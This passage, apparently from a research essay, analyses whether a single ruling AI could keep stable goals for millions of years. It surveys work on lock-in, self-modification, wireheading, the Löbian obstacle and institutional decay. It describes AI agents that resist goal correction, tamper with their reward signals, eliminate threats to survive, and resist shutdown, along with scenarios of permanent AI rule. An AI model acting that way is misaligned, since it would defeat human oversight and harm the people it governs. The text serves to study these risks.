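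One commenter in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* doubts that any filter could catch every dangerous argument. The commenter imagines a civilization devoted to maximizing pleasure, where an AI finds an apparently convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument is convincing only because of a flaw in how all the civilization's AIs reason, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. A ban on philosophy might miss this argument because it looks like engineering.

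A reply suggests giving most AIs narrow jobs and allowing only a few to work on technology, but adds that this seems like a bad idea. It also argues that a competent, open-minded civilization with plenty of time to check its reasoning would probably avoid such mistakes. The commenter adds that a method of lock-in that gave up 99% of the universe's potential value might be feasible, but few people would want it.

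Some of these defenses could also be unethical. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that resetting minds and subjecting them to certain tests would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and AIs might matter morally too. They think it may be possible to design AIs that such treatment wouldn't harm. If it isn't, a ruler that cared about digital minds would have to give up some of its best protection against drift.

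### Rivals, disloyal AIs and unavoidable threats

Faithful AIs could still be overthrown, so the third claim in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution that starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. The institution could assign a loyal AI to watch every person, though Finnveden and colleagues doubt this would be necessary. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack could do more damage in a highly centralized world.

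Goldstein and Salib call dominance a strong assumption and point out that no institution has ever had it. Liberal democracies hold elections and divide power among branches of government partly to prevent it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values might agree on a compromise and build AIs to enforce it forever. Goldstein and Salib reply that people can already bind themselves through contracts and laws of varying strength, and they see no clear reason why anyone would prefer such a strong and long commitment.

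This is a good reason to doubt that a single ruling AI will ever exist, but it doesn't show that one would fail. By definition, such an AI would already have the dominance that Goldstein and Salib think is hard to achieve.

Their warning that AIs working for a government might have goals of their own still applies after an AI has taken power. A few disloyal agents might not matter if loyal ones could catch them. But if the defenses against drift failed in many agents at once, the ruler would again depend on supporters who might turn against it.

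Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) argues that no ruler could meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which requires it to be able to prevent every threat to its own existence. The universe may eventually reach a state in which nothing can process information, or expand so fast that it tears everything apart. A change in the vacuum of space could spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

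This criticism of the definition is fair, but it hardly affects whether an AI could rule for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the laws of physics limit how long any institution can last. They also make an exception for alien civilizations, which might be stronger than the ruler, but they think contact is probably billions of years away.

More ordinary disasters could come much sooner. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. At that rate, the chance of one within a million years is about 63%, so a ruling AI would have to be hardier than humanity, and it might well be. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants. An AI with nuclear power could survive without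 sunlight or plants, though the people it ruled would still need food.

### Stability and moral improvement

An AI's values might also change because it reasoned well. Finnveden and colleagues concede that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy ambitiously might end up behaving very similarly, whatever values they started with. This could happen if there are moral truths that any careful thinker would discover and act on. In that case, an AI could keep mistaken values indefinitely only by refusing to investigate some questions.

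Such convergence would be good for people living under an imperfect ruler, but nobody knows whether it would happen. Yudkowsky argues that an AI judges its goals by the goals it already has, which suggests that its values might not converge. Even if convergence were possible, the defenses against drift could prevent it.

Suppose a ruling AI gives no weight to autonomy. After years of talking to the people it governs, one of its copies concludes that it has been wronging them. Its supervisors notice that its values no longer match the original's, so they reset it, which preserves the error that harmed people. They would also reset a copy that a clever fanatic had persuaded to persecute a minority, and that reset would protect people.

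Whether blocking change is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the AI is to start with a serious moral error. Suppose that reflection has a 50% chance of correcting such an error if the AI has one, and a 10% chance of introducing one if it doesn't. If the AI has a 30% chance of starting with an error, reflection lowers that chance to 22% (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1), while blocking all change leaves it at 30%. If the AI has only a 10% chance of starting with an error, reflection raises the chance to 14%, so blocking change is better. With these numbers, the two policies are equally good when the initial chance is about 17%.

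A defense that could tell good changes from bad ones would beat both policies. If it let through 80% of corrections but only 20% of new errors, the final chance of error would be about 19% in the first case and 8% in the second. But the AI would have to judge which changes were improvements, and an AI that saw no value in autonomy would probably reject the correction it most needed, which would be to value autonomy.

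MacAskill worries that advanced technology could also remove some of the usual sources of moral progress. He cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may work the same way. If people could choose the values of their children and of the digital minds they created, each generation might pass on its own moral views unchanged. A ruler could design its subjects to approve of it, so that it would not need to watch them for rebellion but would have no critics to tell it when it was wrong.

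Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It might permanently ban weapons of mass destruction and protect free debate, but leave other questions open for centuries. A completely open society would risk being taken over by a group with bad values, which could then lock those values in.

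Under this plan, the AI would still decide when a question was settled. MacAskill warns that a world could begin by fixing only a few minimal moral rules and end up locking in much more. An AI that was already confident of the answer might find each new rule reasonable, even if the answer was wrong.

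## Self-modification: whether an agent can rewrite itself and keep its goals

The defenses described so far protect an AI's goals against accidents and gradual drift. But a ruling AI might also rewrite itself on purpose, to think faster or handle problems its makers didn't foresee, and a rewrite could change its goals as well as its abilities. The usual reason to expect its goals to survive is that the AI would want to keep them.

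### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect their goals from change. An agent picks the action that best serves its current goals. If it changed those goals, it would pursue something else, and its current goals would probably go unmet. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, which would make it work against what it had wanted.

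The same reasoning makes an agent careful about other rewrites. A faster algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, but a rewrite that subtly altered its goals would do damage for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving AIs to study themselves closely and write out their goals explicitly before changing anything.

The argument assumes that the agent has definite goals, can foresee how a rewrite would affect its later behavior, and judges that behavior by its current goals. The agent must also recognize which rewrites would affect its goals, and this could be difficult if those goals are spread across billions of numbers in a neural network.

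Omohundro defends the first assumption with an example from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so competition pushes agents toward consistent goals. A single ruling AI would have no competitors, but Omohundro would still expect it to remove its inconsistencies, because an AI that examines its own design can find weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

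He also lists three exceptions. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting the number stored in its goal file to be zero. It might delete part of a very long goal to save memory if it expected never to need that part. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal it to others to deter attacks. The last exception would matter less to a ruler without rivals, but an AI might change its goals for strategic reasons before it took power.

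### Three ways to judge a future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. They also showed that it fails for some kinds of agents. In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step: what to do in the world, and what goal or decision rule to use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agents:

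- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future situation by the goal it will have at that time.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present goal, but fails to take into account that a rewrite will change how it acts.
- A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present goal and correctly predicts how its rewritten self would act.

One example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal of winning with a goal that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

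Suppose the AI expects to score 0.5 per round if it keeps trying to win, but only 0.1 by the original goal after the change, because it would then play carelessly. It values each round at 90% of the one before, so a constant score of 1 per round would be worth 10 in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …).

| Agent | Value it expects if it keeps its goal | Value it expects if it replaces its goal | What it does |
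|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces the goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent judges the future by the goal it will have then, so it wants to switch to a goal that anything would satisfy. The ignorant agent sees no difference between changing its goal and keeping it, so it has no reason to want the change but might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse, because it judges the future by its present goal and understands what a rewrite would do.

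Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version will serve the original goal as well as the first version would have. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster. The theorem holds even if the agent can make any change to itself at any time, so nobody has to forbid or punish self-modification.

This suggests that a ruling AI could be stable, but it applies equally to one with bad values. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a mistaken goal would resist correction. If its designers had meant its goal to change as it learned, it would want to rewrite itself so that it stopped learning.

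An AI could avoid this second problem if learning were part of its goal, as it would be under extrapolated volition. But if an AI's only goal is to maximize safety, and its designers added a mechanism that gives freedom more weight whenever people complain, the AI has a reason to disable that mechanism.

### Wireheading

An agent wireheads when it interferes with its own measure of success instead of achieving what the measure was meant to track. The name comes from experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centers of their brains pressed a button for stimulation and ignored food. Everitt and colleagues use the word only for tampering with the rewards or evidence that reach an agent, and their theorem does not rule out such tampering. The realistic chess player would keep its goal of a high reported score, but it might hack the chess program to report wins that never happened.

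In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. They considered four idealized agents, each extremely good at pursuing one aim, and concluded that three of them would use the box.

An agent that seeks reward would set the box to report the maximum reward. Let *r* be the average reward it could earn honestly, on a scale from 0 to 1. It would start using the box, at the latest, once it put the probability that the box existed above 1/(2 − *r*). This threshold is 67% if *r* is 0.5 and 91% if *r* is 0.9. A more successful agent needs stronger evidence, but a capable one would probably find it eventually.

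An agent whose goal is to see certain observations would use the box when faking them was quicker than producing them for real. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly would use it to feed itself predictable ones. The only agent that would not keep using the box is one that wants to learn as much as possible, because made-up observations would teach it little about the outside world.

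Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent that seeks reward behaves exactly like one whose only aim is survival. The box gives it the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact, so it only has to prevent anyone from changing the code. It can still see the real world, which helps it defend itself. The agents that want particular observations or correct predictions have to replace what they see, so they lose sight of the real world. Ring and Orseau suggest that the agent with a goal might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

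A ruling AI of the first type might keep power for a very long time while losing all interest in governing. Its rule would be stable, but its yearly benefit *g* could fall far below zero if people depended on it for food or security. A blinded ruler would be more likely to lose power. Ring and Orseau support most of their claims with informal arguments, and the comparison with a survival agent allows only two programs, the original and a useless one.

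The main remedy is to give an AI goals about the world instead of its own signals. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If the robot's goal is a high count, it can raise the count directly, but if its goal is to win games, changing the counter doesn't help. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends a similar approach, in which the agent uses its model to infer the state of the world and scores that state.

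The remedy requires an accurate model. The paper argues that an agent with a bad model would fail in simpler ways anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But a ruling AI could have an excellent model of physics and economics and a poor one of what people experience, and a goal about people's experience would depend on the poor one.

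### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem requires an agent that chooses perfectly, and no real agent does. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that when an agent's choices fall slightly short of the best ones, self-modification can make its performance exponentially worse over time.

The problem arises because the agent discounts the future, meaning that it gives later value less weight. Let γ be the weight it gives each step relative to the one before, and let ε be the most that its choices at the start can cost it, measured by total discounted value. A loss of size δ that begins at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) × δ from the point of view of the first step. The agent can therefore accept a rewrite that causes this loss, as long as the discounted figure is no more than ε. The worst possible loss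 at step *t* is

min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most value anyone could obtain from that point on.

For instance, if γ is 0.99, the agent can obtain at most 100. Suppose its choices at the start can lose it at most 0.01, a ten-thousandth of that maximum. From there, the worst-case loss doubles about every 69 steps.

| Steps after the start | Worst-case loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
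| 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 700 | 11 |
| 900 | 85 |
| 917 or more | 100 |

A more patient agent would deteriorate more slowly. If γ were 0.9999 and the initial error were the same fraction of the maximum, a total loss would take at least about 92,000 steps.

The agent can also accept a rewrite that behaves terribly after a rare event. If the event has a 1 in 10,000 chance and almost all 100 units would then be lost, the expected loss is only about 0.01 units.

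Other imperfections do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals or beliefs, or discounts the future too heavily, its worst-case loss stays the same over time. It keeps making the best choices according to its own goals and beliefs, so it has no reason to make itself worse. The loss can still be very large, depending on the flaw. With γ at 0.99, an agent that misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.01 because its goals are slightly wrong can lose up to 2 units out of 100. An error of 0.01 in its predictions at each step gives a bound of 99.5 units, and some agents would lose at least half that much.

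These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their model is pessimistic because the agent can rewrite itself in any way, nobody corrects it from outside, and only its first choice has to be nearly optimal. If it stayed within ε of the best choice at every later step, its loss at each step would never exceed ε.

The model assumes no outside correction, which fits a single ruling AI better than it fits most AIs. Its discounting may fit less well. A ruler that gave every year equal weight would count a distant loss in full from the beginning, so it would have no reason to neglect its later competence. But even a small error matters over a very long future, since losing 0.01% of the value of a million years of good government is equivalent to losing a century of it.

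### Why an agent cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound

An AI could try to rule out mistakes by accepting only rewrites that it can prove are safe. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, similarly changes its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. Requiring proof doesn't prevent wireheading, because using a delusion box does increase the score of an agent that wants reward. The requirement also faces a problem in logic that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls the Löbian obstacle.

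Suppose that an AI called A takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor, B, that follows the same rule. A can't check all of B's future actions one by one, because a smarter agent will do things that A can't predict. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a related difficulty: a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world. A therefore needs a general argument:

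1. B will act only if it finds a proof that its action is safe.
2. If B finds a proof that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, everything B does will be safe.

A can establish the first step by examining B's code, but for the second it has to trust B's proofs. If B reasons by the same mathematical rules as A, then A has to prove that every safety claim provable from those rules is true.

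Löb's theorem prevents a reliable system of rules from proving that all its proofs reach true conclusions, including proofs it hasn't seen. The theorem applies to any system that can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", then it can already prove X. A system that could prove this sentence for every X could therefore prove every X, including that 0 equals 1 and that a dangerous action is safe. A reliable system can prove the sentence only for statements that it can prove anyway.

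The reason involves a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if there is a proof of S, then X is true".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The system can check that the proof exists, and S then implies X, so there is also a proof of X.
2. The system trusts its own proofs of X. So if there is a proof of S, X is true.
3. But that is exactly what S states, so the system has now proved S.
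4. Since there is a proof of S, it follows that X is true.

Nothing in the argument depended on what X was. The trust in step 2 did all the work.

An AI can still trust a successor that uses weaker rules. Systems can be ranked in levels so that each level can prove the one below is reliable. An AI at level 10 can then approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8. After ten rewrites the AI is at level 0 and can't approve any successor. Starting at a higher level allows more rewrites, but each AI can prove less than the one before, even if it is faster and has more data.

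The Löbian obstacle limits what A can prove about B, but B might still be safe. If A insisted on proof, it would eventually stop rewriting itself, so it would keep its goals but stop improving. Its goals would be in danger only if it accepted something weaker than proof to keep improving.

### Ways around the Löbian obstacle

Some proposed solutions still require proof. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless chains of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The loss of power along the chain can therefore be avoided in at least some cases.

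*Paradoxes of rational agency* also suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent only has to decide whether to trust particular conclusions. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. But Omohundro doubts that such limits would hold. If a forbidden change would serve an AI's goals, the AI would look for a way around the limit, perhaps by building a separate agent to do the forbidden calculations, so the limit would hold only if the AI itself wanted to keep it.

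Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of the standard logics of knowledge and belief, and that these logics become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves. It proposes two alternatives that avoid Löb's theorem but still describe knowledge and belief in a recognizably human way.

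Agents could also do without certainty about their successors. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An AI can be 99.9% confident in its successor's judgment without claiming that its own rules are infallible. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this idea, defining an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

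Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire plan in advance, covering every situation it might face. They assume that rewards depend only on the agent's outward behavior. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan then produces the same behavior without it. Both plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because no powerful agent could work out every future choice at once, and the agent in the result never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. A more realistic agent decides as it goes, but can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent must press a red or green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

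Green is the better plan. But if the agent thinks there is a chance *q* that it chose red the other time, red is worth 5*q* dollars and green 10(1 − *q*) dollars, so it will choose red if *q* is above two-thirds. An agent that noticed this weakness might want to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues prove that it won't, assuming that such failures never happen, but they admit that this assumes most of what they wanted to show. They describe their theorems as mathematical sketches.

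Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. An agent that uses it comes to trust its own future probabilities. If it learned that its later self would be confident in a statement, it would become confident too. But this trust is guaranteed only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long it takes to develop, and an agent that trusts its later self's beliefs might still distrust that self's goals or choices. LessWrong's list of posts on *Tiling Agents* includes one called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

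### Whether practical systems need proofs

Developers train a new AI model, test it and watch how it behaves, without proving that it shares the old model's goals. A ruling AI could approve its successors in the same way, and the Löbian obstacle would not arise. Engineers also prove many useful facts about particular programs, even though no method can do this for every program. An AI could likewise accept only changes it could prove safe, though it would then reject some safe changes that it couldn't prove safe.

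The strongest reason to want proofs is that an AI could rewrite itself many times. If it rewrites itself ten times and tests each new version thoroughly, a 1% risk of losing its goals each time leaves about a 90% chance that they survive. If it rewrites itself a billion times, the risk per rewrite must be about 1 in 10 billion for the same chance, and no feasible number of tests could establish that directly.

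Even a flawless proof would cover only what its premises describe. The AI would need a precise mathematical statement of its goal and an accurate description of its hardware and surroundings. A proof that the rewritten AI would never harm a "person" would be little use if the definition of a person was wrong. Proofs are therefore most useful for narrow properties, such as showing that a faster program gives the same answers as a slower one. If a rewrite changes how an AI understands the world, it may be unclear what the AI would have to prove.

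### When a new view of the world leaves a goal undefined

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this last problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If an agent defines its goal in terms of that model and then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer refer to anything.

De Blanc imagines an AI that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Nobody has tampered with its goal, but the AI can't tell whether any situation satisfies that goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't help here, because an agent can't judge the future by its present goal if it can't apply that goal.

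In a simpler example from de Blanc, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc proposes finding the translation between the four-place and five-place models that makes their predictions match as closely as possible, both about what happens when the agent moves and about what it will see.

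The computer's best translation matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one. It treated the new middle place as about half the old second place and half the old third. The agent's goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end.

Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left. Under the same translation, the new second place would score 1 and the new middle place about 0.5. That result is reasonable, but nobody chose it. A ruling AI that translated its goals in a similar way could end up counting some new kind of being as half a person.

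De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and the computation becomes impractical when that number is large. His search also found several possible translations, depending on where it started, and he reports the best of ten runs. In a more complicated case, two copies of an AI could settle on different translations of the same goal.

An agent could avoid these crises by defining its goal entirely in terms of its own inputs, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. But it would then have the same reason as Ring and Orseau's agents to tamper with those inputs. Goals that better protect an AI from wireheading also depend more on its model of the world.

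People have kept their values through many changes of this kind. They still wanted warm houses after physicists revised their account of heat, partly because a good new theory has to agree with the old one about familiar cases. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values. Agreement about familiar cases would probably also protect an AI's everyday goals, such as preventing hunger. It would help less with questions people have never had to settle, such as whether two identical copies of a happy mind are worth twice as much as one.

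### How the risk adds up over many rewrites

If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

As with MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", the goal is much more likely to survive if the risk per rewrite falls quickly enough. If the first rewrite has a 0.1% risk and each later risk is a tenth smaller than the last, the risks add up to only 1% (0.1% ÷ 0.1). The goal then has about a 99% chance of surviving indefinitely.

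| Risk of corruption, starting at 0.1% | Survives 100 rewrites | Survives 1,000 | Survives 10,000 | Survives indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Falls by 1% each time | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Falls by 10% each time | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Is 0.1% divided by the number of the rewrite | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99% | 0% |

In the last row, the second rewrite has half the risk of the first, the third has a third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so the goal would eventually be lost. But the sum grows so slowly that the goal's chance of survival would not fall to 50% until about 10³⁰¹ rewrites, so a ruler could in practice treat the goal as permanent.

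It is hard to say which row is most realistic. A smarter AI should be better at finding mistakes, and it could learn from earlier rewrites. But its successor would be more complicated, and each version would have to check something more capable than itself. Corruption can also make later corruption more likely, because an AI whose goal has changed will check its successors against the new goal.

An independent check would help. If an unmodified earlier version caught 90% of corrupted goals before the new version took over, a constant risk of 0.1% per rewrite would fall to 0.01%, and the chance of the original goals surviving 1,000 rewrites would rise from 37% to 90%.

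Goals can also change a little at a time, without any single rewrite looking alarming. Suppose each rewrite shifts the weight an AI gives to human freedom by 0.01 percentage points. If the shifts are in random directions, the weight will typically move by about 0.3 points over 1,000 rewrites. If they are all downward, perhaps because freedom makes governing slightly less efficient, it will fall by 10 points. An AI that began by giving freedom 10% of the total weight would then give it none.

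A single ruling AI could also reduce the danger by rewriting itself less often. An AI with rivals might have to keep improving or lose power, but an unchallenged ruler could stop after, say, 20 rewrites. If each rewrite carried a 0.1% risk of losing its goal, the goal would have about a 98% chance of surviving all 20. The AI would then have to govern a changing world with the abilities it had when it stopped, unless it also slowed those changes.

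## Decay, internal conflict and halting

If an AI protected its goals by no longer rewriting itself, it would still have to make small adjustments as the world changed. Over centuries, these adjustments could leave it slow, rigid and hard to repair, even if its goals stayed the same. It could also split into factions or stop working.

### Why large systems lose flexibility

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson asks why some systems keep improving while others decay. Software is his clearest example of decay. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware and customers, usually without much of a plan, so parts that used to work separately come to depend on one another. Further changes become harder, so programmers make fewer of them. Reorganizing the program restores some flexibility, but only for a while. Programmers almost always end up discarding a large program and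 writing a new one.

A simple model shows why interdependence makes a system hard to change. Suppose each change to one part forces an average of *m* changes to other parts, and each of those forces *m* more. If *m* is below 1, the first change leads to an average of 1/(1 − *m*) changes in total. That is 2 changes when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *m* is above 1, the changes may never end. A system can therefore seem healthy for a long time, then become almost impossible to change when its parts become only slightly more interdependent.

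Hanson thinks legal systems become tangled in a similar way, although rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older companies tend to grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. But a biosphere keeps accumulating innovations even though every organism dies, because new organisms replace the old. An industry with many competing firms keeps innovating for the same reason, but innovation slows when a few firms dominate.

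Hanson asks whether a world government might be more like a single aging organism than like a biosphere, since no rival could replace it. He is writing about human government, where officials without foreign rivals are also freer to fight each other over the benefits of power. An AI might have no self-interested officials, but its code, laws and the infrastructure it ran could still become tangled. He wonders whether keeping global governance simple and modular, with few dependencies, would be enough to prevent decay. If so, an AI that only kept the peace would be less likely to decay than one that ran the whole economy.

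### Evidence from states and companies

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues examined premodern states with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then leveled off. According to Curry's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), their two datasets, one of 324 states and the other of 291 political units, gave similar results. A Santa Fe Institute press release, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), adds that the pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China.

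States may age because they recover more slowly from each new shock. Curry gives the example of the Pueblo societies of what is now the southwestern United States, which went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. Slower recovery could also be a warning sign under a ruling AI. If small power failures that once took an hour to fix began to take a day, the system would probably be losing its ability to survive a large one.

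An earlier study, Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), concluded that old empires were no more likely to collapse than young ones. It covered 41 empires, which lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. That implies a constant risk of about 0.45% a year. Scheffer and colleagues had a much larger sample, so their result is probably the better guide to premodern states.

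Companies don't seem to become more likely to die as they age either. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied 26,561 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009. It counted a firm as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Whatever a firm's age, it had roughly a 50% chance of disappearing within the next ten years, though somewhat fewer firms than expected died in their first few years on the market. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* describes a similar result for British companies, half of which survived each decade. Of 1,513 companies, 19 lasted from 1948 to 2018, compared with the 12 or so that a constant 50% survival rate would predict.

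The difference between the two patterns matters greatly over long periods. Suppose two rulers each start with a 0.2% yearly risk of collapse. If the first ruler's risk never changes, it has about a 14% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the second ruler's risk rises steadily to 1% over 200 years and then stays there, its chance is about 0.01%.

Neither pattern applies directly to a single AI, partly because the researchers counted more than collapse as an ending. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the company deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), a state can end through complete collapse, but also through a new dynasty or a change of political form, such as Rome's change from republic to empire. Some of these endings are more like replacing a ruler than losing the ability to govern.

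A ruler without rivals could not suffer conquest or a hostile takeover, so it should last longer than these figures suggest. But it could also stay in power for centuries after it stagnates, while another firm may buy a stagnant company within a few years. For a single AI, decay may therefore reduce *g*, the yearly benefit of its rule, long before it shortens *T*, the length of that rule.

The causes of aging might also be different under an AI. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing inequality, institutions that exploit the population, and increasing complexity. A well-meaning AI could try to avoid the first three. Complexity is closest to Hanson's argument, but the finding that risk rises with age does not show how much of the rise comes from complexity.

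### Whether an AI could rebuild itself

Old software, unlike an aging human body, can be replaced with a new version. A ruling AI could design a clean new version of itself with the same goals, move its work over and delete the old version. If it did this often enough, it might never become badly tangled.

Rebuilding the AI is also risky, because the new version might have different goals or fail to work. The best schedule depends on both this risk and the risk of collapse between rebuilds. Suppose an AI's yearly risk of collapse starts at zero after each rebuild and rises by 0.001 percentage points a year, reaching 0.1% after a century. Suppose also that each rebuild has a fixed chance of ending its rule.

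| Time between rebuilds | Risk of each rebuild | Average length of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never rebuilds | None | About 400 years |
| 200 years | 1% | About 1,000 years |
| 45 years | 1% | About 2,200 years |
| 10 years | 1% | About 950 years |
| 4.5 years | 0.01% | About 22,000 years |

If each rebuild carries a 1% risk, rebuilding every 45 years is close to ideal, and rebuilding every 10 years is about as bad as rebuilding every 200. Making each rebuild a hundred times safer lets the AI do it ten times as often and rule about ten times as long. Rebuilding can therefore greatly slow the effects of decay if each rebuild is safe enough.

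The AI would also have to notice that it needed rebuilding. A company replaces its software when customers complain or competitors move ahead. A ruler without competitors might compare itself only with its own past performance and miss a gradual decline.

Finally, the AI could rewrite its own code more easily than it could reorganize the society it governed. After a thousand years, billions of people might have arranged their homes, jobs and contracts around its old rules. A new version would have to keep most of those rules or disrupt many lives, so some of the tangled old rules would remain after every rewrite.

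### Copies and parts that turn against the whole

A large AI would probably consist of many copies and specialized parts, and some of them could become rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger call one version of this a fork, where a second copy of the AI appears with slightly different settings and about the same resources. They imagine a parent AI that builds a child AI, tests it and decides to shut it down, but the child resists. A child that shared the parent's goals exactly might accept the decision, but the children that fail the test are the most likely to have different goals and therefore to resist.

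Conflict could also start within one system. An AI might give one part the goal of growing food and another the goal of preventing floods, and both might need the same land. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that such parts could become sub-agents that fight for resources and control, as factions do in nations. A self-centered sub-agent could spread like a virus at the expense of the system.

Their historical example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to discover new rules. They call it the first self-improving AI and say it was killed by a rule that copied itself. A programmer could remove a bad rule from such a program and restart it. A single ruling AI would have to do this itself, perhaps while the bad rule was interfering with the part that looked for faults.

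Whether a self-copying rule takes over depends on how quickly the system deletes it, so a small weakness in the defenses can turn a minor fault into a disaster. If the number of copies doubles every hour and the system then deletes 60% of them, the number falls by 20% an hour and the rule dies out. If the system deletes only 40%, the number grows by 20% an hour, and one copy becomes a million in about 76 hours.

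A very large AI could not prevent every such fault. If it had a million sub-agents and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of turning against it, there would be a 63% chance of at least one rebel each year. The AI would therefore need to contain rebellions, which would be hard if the rebels multiplied quickly or if the loyal agents shared their fault.

Distance makes containment harder. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the minds of robots on space expeditions to be difficult to control, because signals can't travel faster than light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so news of a revolt there would take more than four years to reach Earth, and any response would take at least as long to arrive. If the rebels doubled their industry every year, it would have grown more than 250-fold by then.

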